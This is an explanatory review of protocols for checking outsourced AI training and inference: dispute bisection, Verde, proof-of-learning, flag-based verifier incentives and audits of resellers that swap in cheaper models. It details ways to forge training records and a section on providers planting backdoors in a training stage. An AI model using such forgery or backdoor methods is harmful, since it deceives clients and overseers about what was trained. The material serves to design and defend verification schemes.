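2. The provider must point to a mistake in the list. It can't find one, because 0 + 4 = 4 and 4 + 10 = 14, so it loses.

If the provider's answer had been 14 and the challenger's running totals had ended in 15, the provider could have pointed to the error in the challenger's second addition. With tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the full job takes a billion multiplications, but the judges check only one. Both parties put down deposits beforehand, and the loser's deposit compensates the honest party for its work and the client for the delay.

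Bisection leaves judges so little work that Jain and colleagues assume more than half of them will do it unpaid. But it doesn't reduce the work of discovering that an answer is wrong. For that, they assume either that each solution has at least one participant able and willing to check it fully, or that a fixed share of participants will each check a part. They suggest that a challenger could be a rival provider that has already computed the answer while competing for the same job. Checking would then take almost no extra work, but someone would still have to pay for the duplicated computation.

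### Verde

Ordinary bisection is awkward for neural networks because the state of a large model takes up many gigabytes. Arun and colleagues designed Verde to settle training disputes in two phases.

A referee can find the training step where two providers diverged by comparing their checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Each provider saves perhaps 20 checkpoints and sends the referee their hashes. The referee finds the first interval that ends in different hashes, and both providers rerun it with 20 new checkpoints. They repeat this process until only one training step remains. Each provider reruns less than 6% of the job in total. With 100 checkpoints at each level, that falls to about 1%, but for a model with eight billion parameters the storage grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

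The second phase finds the operation within that step. Each provider lists the step's operations in a fixed order, with hashes of the numbers entering and leaving each one. At the first difference, the referee looks at what the providers disagree about:

- If they used different operations, the referee compares them with the model that the client specified.
- If they used different inputs, it traces those inputs to an earlier operation or a checkpoint that both providers accept.
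- If they agree on the operation and inputs but report different outputs, it reruns the operation.

All of this requires honest providers to get bit-for-bit identical results. Verde's library of reproducible operators is meant to ensure this by fixing the order of every addition. The table shows how much extra running time Arun and colleagues measured compared with standard software.

| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
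|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Two providers running the eight-billion-parameter model this way use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run. These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU, but large models usually run at lower precision on several GPUs.

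Part of the slowdown comes from giving up Nvidia's fast routines, whose source code is secret. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang and Deng (2026) reverse-engineered the arithmetic of Nvidia's matrix library and rebuilt it to give bit-for-bit identical results. They also wrote a tool that determines, without running them, whether two compiled GPU programs are bitwise equivalent. A verifier could use it to find out in advance whether its software will reproduce a provider's results.

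Verde leaves the verifier's dilemma open and names incentives as unfinished work, since someone must pay providers for the original job and for taking part in disputes. It also calls for providers that are unlikely to collude or share a fault, as two companies renting the same data center might.

Gensyn, where most of Verde's developers work, has since put parts of the system to use. According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, Verde runs in Judge, a service in which AI models give verdicts that others can recheck. Gensyn also uses the reproducible operators in a separate product, REE, which runs a model and issues a receipt recording the model, prompt, settings and output. In April 2026 Gensyn reported cutting the overhead of REE's reproducible mode by a factor of three. By November, its documentation listed support for models of up to 72 billion parameters, spread over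 several GPUs if necessary.

A quick test shows only whether a receipt is consistent and unaltered. A verifier has to rerun the model to find out whether it produced the output. The verifier also needs the right version of the software, since Gensyn warns that some older receipts no longer reproduce under the current release.

Checking can be worth paying for when enough money depends on the result. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* describes markets in which traders bet on questions that an AI model will settle. The creator of each market fixes the model in advance, and anyone can rerun its decision. A trader who has lost a thousand dollars has good reason to spend six on a rerun if a successful challenge would return the money. An ordinary client may have much less at stake in any one reply.

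Cheaper checks also reduce cheating, because the equilibrium cheating rate is proportional to g, the cost of a check. Gensyn points out that a verifier can process a finished reply in a single pass, instead of generating it token by token. If this cut the cost of a check from six dollars to sixty cents, the cheating rate in the earlier example would fall from 10% to 1%.

### Audits that the protocol orders

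In another version of Verde, one provider runs the whole training job, and a blockchain then picks one interval between checkpoints at random. A second provider reruns only that interval. Proof of Sampling uses similar random audits for AI inference.

The verifier no longer decides whether an audit happens, but it could still skip the work by copying the trainer's hash for the end of the interval. As with two providers, the protocol must hide that hash until the verifier submits its own. The verifier then has to report a value it can't guess, rather than just "success", so the theorem no longer applies.

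This works only if the trainer doesn't pass the hash to the verifier. Choosing the verifier at random from a large pool makes such collusion harder, as long as most of the pool is independent of the trainer.

### Planting errors for verifiers to find

Another remedy is to plant errors so that verifiers always have something to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner's TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computation from a blockchain, deliberately inserts false results and rewards verifiers for finding them. If a share f of all results are planted errors, the bounty is B and a check costs g, then checking pays for itself on average when fB ≥ g, even if no provider ever cheats. With a six-dollar check and a sixty-dollar bounty, at least one result in ten must be a planted error.

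The client still pays for the checking, since bounties on planted errors average six dollars a batch, but a verifier can earn them only by checking. Whoever plants the errors must keep them secret, and verifiers must not share what they find. If every finder received the full bounty, ten verifiers could each check a tenth of the batches, share their findings and each claim the full bounty for every error.

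Planting false training runs is harder. Zhao and colleagues explain that a run with just a few false stages takes almost as much computation to produce as an honest one. A run of pure nonsense takes very little, but a verifier will spot it after checking one stage and learn to check only one. Their capture-the-flag protocol instead plants harmless differences.

Training uses random numbers, for instance to decide the order in which the model sees its data. The protocol gives each stage three permitted seeds, one normal and two called flag 1 and flag 2. All three produce valid training. The provider secretly uses flag seeds for some of the stages, say 20%, and commits to a list of them before the verifiers begin. For each stage selected for checking, a verifier then does the following:

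1. It reruns the stage with the normal seed. If the result matches, it reports "normal".
2. If the result doesn't match, it tries one of the flag seeds, chosen at random. If that matches, it reports that flag.
3. If that doesn't match either, it reports the other flag without testing it, because it expects cheating to be rare.

Suppose rerunning one stage costs 1 and correctly naming a flag earns 11, roughly the minimum reward that Zhao and colleagues require when a fifth of the stages carry flags. A correct "normal" earns nothing, and any wrong report incurs a penalty of 22. Honest checking takes an average of 1.2 reruns per stage, so it earns an average of 0.2 × 11 − 1.2 = 1 per stage. A verifier that always reports "normal" without checking loses an average of 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 per stage.

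The scheme uses two kinds of flag so that the verifier has a reason to do the second rerun. If there were only one kind, the verifier could report a flag as soon as the normal seed failed. With two kinds, guessing which one it is at that point loses 5.5 on average, while doing the second rerun earns 11 − 1 = 10.

Zhao and colleagues tested the protocol on small image-recognition networks. Five verifiers each checked 50 of 1,000 stages, and each spent about 6% of the original training time. At the rewards above, the client would pay the five verifiers about 55% of the cost of training. If they checked ten stages each, the client would pay them 11%.

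A cheating provider can label a faked stage as a flag. The first two seeds a verifier tries won't match, so each honest verifier names one of the flags at random. The stage passes if at least three of the five verifiers agree with the provider's list, so the provider has a 50% chance of being caught. That chance falls to 31% if one verifier colludes with the provider and to 12.5% if two do. If three collude, they can approve anything.

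Collusion is tempting because the provider knows where the flags are. It could sell their locations to the verifiers, who would then collect every reward without rerunning any stages. Verifiers could also divide up the stages and share their findings. Requiring verifiers to commit to their reports before revealing them prevents copying but not voluntary sharing.

### Comparing verifiers with each other

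Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's, which is useful when nobody knows the truth. *It Takes Two* combines peer prediction with flags and gives an example with two verifiers.

In this example, half of the stages carry flags, with equal numbers of each kind. Each verifier checks a random half of the stages and reports the others as normal, so it finds a given flag half the time. The table shows what a verifier receives for each stage, as a multiple of the cost of one rerun. The rows are its own report and the columns are the other verifier's.

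| | Normal | Flag 1 | Flag 2 | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.10 | −7.16 | −7.16 | −1.08 |
| Flag 1 | −1.54 | 6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 |
| Flag 2 | −1.54 | −4.46 | 6.47 | −1.24 |
| False | −2.20 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 7.40 |

Suppose the other verifier is honest and no provider cheats. A verifier that has found flag 1 knows the other has a 50% chance of having found it too. Reporting the flag earns an average of 0.5 × 6.47 − 0.5 × 1.54 = 2.47, which leaves a profit of 0.47 after the 2 spent on reruns. If the verifier reported "normal" instead, it would lose 4.53.

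A verifier that never checks knows only that the other verifier will report "normal" three-quarters of the time and a flag otherwise. If it always reports "normal", its average payoff is 0.75 × 2.10 − 0.25 × 7.16, a loss of about 0.22 per stage. Its best option without checking is to report "false" every time, which still loses 0.20. An honest verifier makes an average profit of 0.28, so checking is the best response to an honest partner. This holds as long as fewer than about 4.5% of the stages are false.

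But the guarantee depends on the other verifier being honest. If both always report "normal", each earns 2.10 per stage for no work, and neither gains by changing its own report, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. It pays over seven times as much as honest checking. Another equilibrium, in which both always report "false", pays 7.40.

The client might notice that two verifiers never find a flag, so the verifiers could agree beforehand on a believable pattern of made-up flags on a quarter of the stages, and earn an average of 3.19. To expose them, the client would have to compare their reports with the provider's own list of flags.

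With more verifiers, the protocol scores each one against the average of the rest, so a small colluding group has less influence. *It Takes Two* proves how large a group the protocol can withstand, but with the payments in this example, the proof allows for two colluding verifiers only if there are at least 149 in all. The proof also assumes that colluding verifiers don't pool what they observe. If they do, one can check and the others can copy its report. *It Takes Two* treats this as fairly harmless because at least one of them has checked, but the client then pays for several checks and gets one.

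### The record of blockchain rollups

Optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside Ethereum and post the results there, have relied on challenges for years. Ethereum treats a result as final unless somebody challenges it in time. Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)* puts the usual challenge period at seven days and the value held in these systems at over $30 billion. Arbitrum and Optimism, two of the main rollups, both settle disputes by bisection.

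In theory, one honest participant is enough to protect a rollup. Coutinho's *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* (2024) describes the reasoning that anyone can secure a rollup by running its software on a laptop. This holds only if the rollup lets anyone issue a challenge, and for years some did not. According to Eco's *What Is an Optimistic Rollup*, Optimism relied on a privileged group that could reverse false results until Optimism introduced its proof system in 2024. By 2026, both Optimism and Arbitrum accepted challenges from anyone.

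Successful challenges to fraudulent results appear to be very rare on the large rollups, although reliable counts are hard to find. Their rarity is weak evidence of deterrence. For years outsiders couldn't challenge results, so the lack of challenges in that period is no evidence of whether they were checking. The rarity of challenges since then could mean that the threat of losing a deposit keeps operators honest, that operators protect their reputations, or that nobody is checking closely enough to find a false result. The mixed equilibrium doesn't fit well because it predicts a low but steady rate of fraud and challenges.

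There is some direct evidence of checking. Optimism distributes *op-challenger*, a program that checks for false claims and disputes them automatically, so its users don't have to decide each time whether a check is worthwhile. However, a fault in a widely used program could stop many users' checks at once. In April 2026, Optimism issued important security fixes for *op-challenger* and required all users to upgrade. Deliberately posting false results, with safeguards, and recording how many are challenged would better test whether anyone is checking.

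Even a good record of checking on rollups would be weak evidence that people will check AI services. An exchange that accepts money from a rollup may already recompute every transaction on its own copy of the network, so it notices a false result with almost no extra work. It could also lose its own money if it missed one. A verifier hired to rerun someone else's language model usually has no other use for the output and loses nothing if the original was wrong.

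## How can incentives secure the training of a model?

Training a large model takes so much computing that few clients could rerun a job just to check it. But a training run consists of many small steps, and a verifier with a good record of the run can rerun a few of them. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a record to let the owner of a stolen model show who trained the model, and to let a client who had split a training job among outside machines check their work.

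### Checkpoints as evidence

A model's behavior depends on its weights, which may number in the millions or billions. At each training step, the program processes a small batch of data and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. An epoch is one pass through all the data. Jia and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps.

In their scheme, the provider saves a checkpoint of the weights at regular intervals. It also records which data went into each batch, a hash of that data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The verifier then does the following:

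1. It tests whether the starting weights look random. Without this test, a thief could present a finished model as a lucky starting point. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the weights failed the test after an average of seven training steps. A provider that starts from an existing model has to supply that model's record too.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and picks out the largest moves in each epoch.
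3. It reruns the steps in those intervals and accepts each one if its own weights end up within a set distance of the provider's.

The verifier checks the largest moves because a thief could otherwise hide a single false one. Suppose the thief trains a new model briefly, jumps to the stolen weights and continues training from there. Every interval is genuine except the jump. A verifier that reran 200 random steps would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. But in the experiments, the jump was much larger than any real step, so checking the largest move in each epoch was enough to find it.

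The verifier has to tolerate small differences because rounding errors build up during training. When Jia and colleagues reran a single step on CIFAR-10, the weights differed from the original by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they reran the whole job from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, the difference was about 96% of that distance. A verifier therefore has to start each check from a saved checkpoint.

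The scheme doesn't change the training itself, and many developers already save a checkpoint every epoch. But the further apart the checkpoints are, the more training the verifier has to rerun for each check. If an epoch has about 390 steps and the verifier checks one interval per epoch, saving one checkpoint per epoch means rerunning the whole job. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the verifier reruns about 26% of the job, and the provider stores about four times as many checkpoints. With a checkpoint every step, the verifier reruns only 0.26%, but the provider stores 390 times as many checkpoints as it would with one per epoch.

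Jia and colleagues conjectured but could not prove that forging a training record takes at least as much computation as training the model. They reasoned that a thief who works backwards from the finished weights needs at least one training step's worth of computation to reconstruct each step. They also warned that a thief who knew how many weight updates the verifier checks could make that many genuine updates large enough to attract all the checks, leaving the forged updates unchecked.

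### Forged records

Later that year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged records with less work than honest training. They first tried training for a short time and then altering one batch of images so that a single training step would lead to the stolen weights. This failed, probably because altering images gives too little control over the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while the smaller of the two networks has about 270,000 weights.

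The successful attacks exploit the verifier's tolerance for rounding error. The forger places false checkpoints so close together that neighboring ones differ by less than this tolerance. It then alters the training images, too slightly for the eye to notice, so that rerunning the training hardly changes the weights. When the verifier reruns the training from one false checkpoint, the result is close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

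On CIFAR-10, forged records of 1,000 to 6,000 steps passed the check and took less time to make than the honest record of 78,000 steps. The attack also worked on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 kinds of object, and on ten categories from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The attack saved time even when the forger's GPU was much slower than the honest trainer's.

All seven authors of the original scheme then joined Congyu Fang in examining what had gone wrong. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that Zhang and colleagues' attack depends on settings that the verifier controls. On CIFAR-100, it failed when they reduced both the gap between checkpoints and the tolerance tenfold. But they also found two attacks that need far less computation:

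- The forger again places the checkpoints very close together, but declares training settings under which every step is tiny, so it doesn't need to alter any data. For each interval, this takes no more computation than running the model once. The forgery passed even when the verifier reran every interval.
- The forger takes advantage of the rule that the verifier checks only the largest moves. Against a verifier that checked five moves per epoch, it made five large genuine moves and invented the rest. The verifier never selected an invented one.

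A tolerance that shrinks with the size of each move stopped all the known attacks, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop others. Such a proof would have to settle several open questions about how models learn, including how rounding errors spread through training. Nobody knows how to calculate the smallest tolerance that would accept a given share of honest steps, or how to choose a few steps whose validity would guarantee that the rest are valid.

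It is also unclear whether knowing the final weights reduces the computation needed to find a valid path to them. Fang and colleagues tried to find one by reordering the training data and by creating artificial data. Neither method worked, but they could not rule out a better one. They recommend that providers commit to their data in advance and timestamp the record, which makes forgery harder but not provably impossible. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists resistance to forgery as unsolved.

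These attacks were designed for a thief who already has a finished model. A lazy provider doesn't have one, but the forgery with tiny steps works for any weights, so the provider could train for a tenth of the agreed time and forge a record of the full run. The client could test the model's accuracy, but it may not know how accurate a fully trained model would have been.

### Making skipped stages unprofitable

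Zhao and colleagues, who plant flags to give verifiers a reason to check, set a less demanding goal for providers, which they call incentive security. A forgery may sometimes succeed, as long as forging earns the provider less on average than honest training.

The client's instructions also fix the data, the learning rate, the starting weights and the random seed that determines the order of the data. The provider can no longer alter the data or declare tiny steps, as the forgers did, and an honest run has only one possible result. In the blockchain version, the seed is a hash of an earlier block and the provider's identity, so the provider can't prepare the run in advance or submit a model that somebody else trained.

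The basic protocol, which assumes an honest verifier, works as follows:

1. The provider divides the job into stages, for instance of one epoch each, and hashes the weights after every stage.
2. It submits all the hashes before it knows which stages the verifier will check.
3. The verifier picks n stages at random, and the provider sends the weights from before and after each of them.
4. The verifier compares these weights with the hashes and reruns the n stages.
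5. If every check succeeds, the provider receives the reward R. Otherwise it receives nothing and pays a fine F, which may be zero.

Suppose the whole job costs the provider C, but it trains only a share x of the stages. Faking a stage costs nothing, and a faked stage always fails a check. The provider then passes n checks with a probability of at most xⁿ, the same expression as in Golle and Mironov's search scheme. Its average profit is at most

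xⁿR − (1 − xⁿ)F − xC.

Honest training earns R − C, so it pays at least as well when

(1 − xⁿ)(R + F) ≥ (1 − x)C.

Since xⁿ is never more than x, this holds for every x as long as R + F ≥ C. No provider would accept a price below its costs, so in this simple case a single check is enough, even without a fine.

The table shows the provider's average profit when R = 2, C = 1 and F = 0. It uses xⁿ as the chance of passing, which is slightly too high because the verifier never picks the same stage twice.

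| Share of stages faked | 1 check | 10 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.89 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier example, the client audited one whole job in a hundred, so a provider could fake an entire job and still get paid 99% of the time. Deterring this required a fine of 79 times the price. Here the client checks a small part of every job, so a provider that fakes the whole job always fails the check. Faking only a small part of the job saves the provider little.

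A single check is a weak deterrent, however. A provider that fakes 1% of the stages lowers its expected profit by only 1%, so a small error in the client's assumptions could make cheating worthwhile. If the client makes fifty checks, the same cheating lowers expected profit by 78%.

Zhao and colleagues also consider providers that race each other, where only the first to finish gets paid. Faking stages then saves time as well as money. Suppose an honest provider wins 36.8% of its races, while one that fakes half the stages wins 60.7%. Providers stop working when a rival wins, so the average cost per race is 0.632 for the honest provider and 0.393 for the cheat. With one check and the same price of 2, the honest provider earns an average profit of 0.10 per race and the cheat earns 0.21. With two checks, the cheat loses an average of 0.09. A client can avoid this problem by giving the job to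 one provider.

### What the checks cost

Zhao and colleagues' general proof requires more checks than these examples. Without a fine, the number of checks must grow with the logarithm of the number of stages. For the race just described, 16 checks are enough for 1,000 stages and 30 for a million. If the provider puts up a stake equal to the price, two checks are enough for any number of stages. These numbers roughly double when the protocol uses flags, because a faked stage disguised as a flag goes undetected half the time.

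For a run of E epochs, checking therefore takes a share O(log E / E) of the training compute without a stake and O(1/E) with one. Both shares shrink towards zero as the run gets longer, whereas the share in Jia and colleagues' scheme stays the same because the verifier checks part of every epoch. Language model developers often use most of their data only once, which would make E equal to one, but a client can define a stage as any fixed number of steps instead of an epoch.

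Sending the weights may be a bigger burden than rerunning the stages. In the experiments, which used models of 52 and 163 megabytes, the provider sent each verifier that checked 50 of 1,000 stages 14–18% as much data as the training had generated. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model are about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. For sixteen checks, the provider would send up to 32 copies, or about half a terabyte.

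Zhao and colleagues tested several kinds of cheating. Models trained in advance, stolen models, randomly generated checkpoints and runs with altered training settings never passed. The researchers count the earlier forgeries among the runs with altered settings. The only cheating providers that ever passed had trained some of the stages honestly. With ten checks, a provider had to train at least 90% of the stages to avoid a loss, which matches the formula.

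These experiments ran on a single computer, so they didn't test the effect of differences between chips. Zhao and colleagues suggest handling such differences with high precision and a tolerance too small for any meaningful attack. A small tolerance is safer here than in the original scheme, since the provider can't choose tiny steps. But rounding errors accumulate within a stage, and after a whole epoch they may exceed a small tolerance. The client would then need shorter stages, identical chips or software that gives exactly the same results on every chip.

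### Trainers who want a faulty model

The calculation assumes that the provider cares only about the payment and its computing costs. Suppose the client pays $20,000 without requiring a stake, and the verifier checks 50 of 1,000 stages. A provider that wants to plant a backdoor trains one stage on data of its own choosing. The verifier has a 5% chance of checking that stage, so the sabotage costs the provider an average of $1,000 in lost payments. A provider that values the backdoor at more than that has a reason to plant it.

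Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some trainers may want to sabotage a model, and mention an intern at ByteDance who attacked a language model's training. They propose limiting both the number of corrupted stages and the damage each can do.

Random checks already limit how many stages a provider can corrupt before it is likely to be caught. In the version with flags, a provider that corrupts more than (2T/n) ln(1/ε) of T stages passes one verifier's checks with probability at most ε. With 1,000 stages, 50 checks and ε = 1%, the limit is 184 stages, so a provider could corrupt almost a fifth of the run before the guarantee gave the client 99% confidence of catching it. Checking a larger share of the stages would lower this limit but take more compute.

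To limit the damage from each stage, the verifier would prioritize stages in which the weights moved unusually far. It doesn't have all the weights, so the provider would also submit a compressed version of every checkpoint, a much shorter list of numbers made by projecting the weights onto random directions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this roughly preserves the distances between checkpoints. The directions depend on a hash of the finished record, so the provider can't tailor its run to them.

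This proposal reuses Jia and colleagues' rule of checking the largest changes, which a forger can evade by keeping false changes small. It also keeps random checks as a backup, but a patient saboteur could still spread a backdoor over several modest changes. Zhao and colleagues leave the detailed design and analysis to future work.

### Rerunning the whole job

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, designed a check that works regardless of the trainer's motives. A client that notices something odd about a model asks an auditor to train it again with the same data and seed. The trainer and auditor both hash their checkpoints and, if the results differ, use bisection to find the first interval in which they diverge. A judge with enough computing power for perhaps one epoch can settle the dispute and penalize whichever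 party was wrong. A trainer that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

As in Verde, an honest trainer and an honest auditor must get identical weights, even on different GPUs. Verde fixes the order of every addition, while Srivastava and colleagues let the order vary and round away the differences. Both parties calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the results to 32 bits after each operation.

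Rounding fails when a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. If the parties were rounding to whole numbers, the trainer's 2.5001 would become 3 and the auditor's 2.4999 would become 2. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The trainer doesn't log a direction for values close to a whole number. If the trainer had 3.0001 and the auditor 2.9999, both would get 3 by ordinary rounding, but an auditor that copied the trainer and rounded down would get 2.

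With this method, three different Nvidia GPUs produced identical weights, both when training a 23-million-parameter image network from scratch and when fine-tuning the 117-million-parameter language model GPT-2. Comparing the weights themselves at every step, as in the original proof-of-learning, would have taken more than 140 times as much storage. But these models are very small by current standards. Developers usually train large models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so calculating at a higher precision would slow training considerably. Cryptographic proofs would also work against any trainer, but in 2024 the most recent system that Srivastava and colleagues cite needed 22 minutes to prove training on one batch of 16 images.

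A full audit finds even a single corrupted step, but the client has to suspect something first, and Srivastava and colleagues mention backdoors that a client can't detect. To guard against those, the client would have to audit jobs at random and pay the auditor for a second training run each time.

Newer designs mostly rely on partial checks. Verde's random-interval version (2025) combines such a check with reproducible software, which Zhao and colleagues' scheme lacks. SEDULity, a 2025 blockchain system by Cao, Doger and Ulukus, builds on an earlier version of Zhao and colleagues' scheme. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, SEDULity keeps the random checks and flags but doesn't have several verifiers vote on each stage. It also schedules jobs so that providers waste less energy competing.

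Partial checks and full audits differ greatly in how well they catch laziness but not in how well they catch careful sabotage. The table compares two ways of rerunning an average of 5% of the work for jobs of 1,000 stages.

| What the client has rerun | Chance of catching a provider that fakes 100 stages | Chance of catching a provider that corrupts one stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random stages of every job | 99.5% | 5% |
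| Every stage of one job in twenty | 5% | 5% |

Checking part of every job works much better against providers that want to save on computing than spending the same effort on checking some jobs in full. Against a provider that corrupts a single stage, the client has to rerun more of the work or put more of the provider's money at risk. If a backdoor is worth $100,000 to the provider and the client reruns 5% of the work, the lost payment and the fine must add up to at least $2 million.

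## How are penalties used to secure AI inference?

A language model produces a reply in seconds, so a client with the right hardware can rerun one in full, which is rarely possible with a training job. But a provider may send millions of replies a day, most of which nobody will check, so even a small saving from cheating on each one adds up.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a provider can make that saving. It can swap in a smaller model from the same family, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama for the 405-billion one. It can also quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits. A 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and needs at least two H100 chips, but at four bits it fills 35 gigabytes and fits on one.

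Resellers can save even more. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists March 2026 prices of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.10 for Qwen3.5-9B. A reseller that charges for Opus but buys Qwen output keeps almost the whole price. A provider could also bill for reasoning tokens it never generated. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one, and customers can't verify the count.

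### Audits of commercial providers

Auditors have tried to measure how common such deviations are by querying services from outside. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) bought about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, generated as many from Meta's published weights, and tested whether both sets could have come from the same model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of probing questions and matches the replies to a database of known models. Fang and colleagues ask for obscure numerical facts on which the real model always gives the same answer, including some it always gets wrong. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*,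 sent the same short prompts many times to six companies hosting a DeepSeek model, and compared the frequency of each reply with the probabilities from DeepSeek's own service.

| Audit | Services tested | Endpoints that deviated |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 9 companies selling Llama models | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2025 | 3 unofficial resellers | 11 of 24 (46%) |
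| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 6 resale platforms | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 6 companies hosting a DeepSeek model | 6 of 6 |

An endpoint here is one model sold by one service. Zhang and colleagues picked three popular resellers from the 17 they found, so their 46% is not an estimate for the whole market. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, and one of them charged GPT-5's full official price.

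A failed test may also have an innocent cause. In a controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time, which would explain only about one of their 11 failures. But when Fang and colleagues ran LLMmap on 16 honest endpoints, it flagged five. In 30 further trials on honest endpoints, most with added instructions such as a customer-support role, LLMmap raised 19 false alarms, Gao and colleagues' test 29, and Fang and colleagues' own method none. Fang and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own method, but *AgentProv* (2026) suggests that the same problem occurs on live services. It found signs of hidden instructions at five of nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and Gao and colleagues' test rejected all five.

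None of the audits could show intent. Wu and colleagues explain that text alone can't prove which part of a service changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose. One of their six routes was openly labelled FP8, an eight-bit format, so its difference from the official service may not have been hidden. The nearest thing to evidence of a motive comes from seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. Fang and colleagues flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

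The tests also miss many substitutions. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its eight-bit version, but the classifiers did no better than chance. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) had more success detecting four-bit versions, though for the smallest models its success depended on the question. A provider can also mix replies from the real model and a substitute. Fang and colleagues could detect this 95% of the time only when at least 15% of the replies came from the substitute, and for some pairs of models the threshold was as high as 55%.

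A reseller can pass a model identification test and still provide worse service. All three resellers in the 2025 audit sold a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that LLMmap identified as genuine, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning budget.

Such tests can help a client decide whether to leave a provider, but they are a poor basis for fines. An honest provider could lose its deposit over a harmless system prompt, and a dishonest one could recognize the test questions and send only those to the real model. Penalty schemes instead select replies the provider has already given and rerun the computation behind them.

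### Proof of Sampling

In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) designed such a scheme for networks in which anyone with suitable hardware can sell inference. Every provider uses the same model, the same random seed and arithmetic that gives identical results on all machines.

1. The client pays a fee and sends a signed prompt to a randomly chosen provider, A.
2. A runs the model and returns its answer with a hash and a signature.
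3. With probability a, the protocol picks a second provider, B, at random. Otherwise it pays A the reward R, and the round ends.
4. If the protocol has picked B, the client sends it the same prompt, and B returns its own answer and hash.
5. If the two hashes match, A and B each receive R, and the client gets part of its fee back.
6. If they differ, the client publishes both hashes, the providers publish the prompt, and all the nodes in the network vote on who was dishonest. A verdict needs two-thirds of the votes. A provider that loses pays a fine F, while an honest one receives R. The client gets its fee back plus a third of the fine.

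The signatures would expose a client that sent the two providers different prompts, and the refund gives the client a reason to go through with the audit.

Suppose provider A controls a share s of the network's nodes. If the protocol happens to pick one of these as B, that node can repeat A's answer and collect a second reward without doing any work. If A works honestly, it therefore earns an average of

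R − C + asR.

If A makes up an answer at no cost, it keeps R when there is no audit, receives 2R when it audits itself, and pays F when somebody else audits it. Its average is

(1 − a)R + 2asR − a(1 − s)F.

The first amount is larger than the second when a(1 − s)(R + F) > C, which gives

a > C/((1 − s)(R + F)).

This is the condition for spot-checking a single provider, except that audits by A's own nodes don't count. With C = 1, R = 1.2, F = 100 and s = 0.2, the protocol has to audit about 1.2% of queries. If A controlled half the network, it would have to audit 2%. Each audit costs one extra reward, so auditing 1.2% of queries adds about 0.015 to the average cost of a query. Paying a second provider for every job would add 1.2.

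Clients can use an answer immediately, without waiting for the challenge period to end, because a rational provider would have answered honestly.

### When the proof fails

Zhang and Wang conclude that honest work by everyone is the only Nash equilibrium in which nobody picks actions at random. Their proof assumes that two providers' answers match only if both were honest or they colluded. This is reasonable for made-up answers, but two providers that independently run the same small model with the shared seed will return identical answers.

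Suppose the small model costs 0.2 to run. If every provider uses it, every audit passes and each provider earns 1.0 per query instead of 0.2. In an audit, B could expose A by running the large model, but B would still receive only R, so it would lose 0.8. Everyone cheating is therefore another Nash equilibrium, however large the fine. The two-provider game has the same problem without a bounty, and a bounty can also fix it here. If B knows that it is auditing and wins the vote, an extra payment of 1 from A's fine would make it better off exposing A.

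The condition also assumes that a provider who cheats and isn't audited gains nothing beyond the reward. If a false answer were worth another 10 to the provider, the protocol in the example would have to audit about 12.4% of queries instead of 1.2%.

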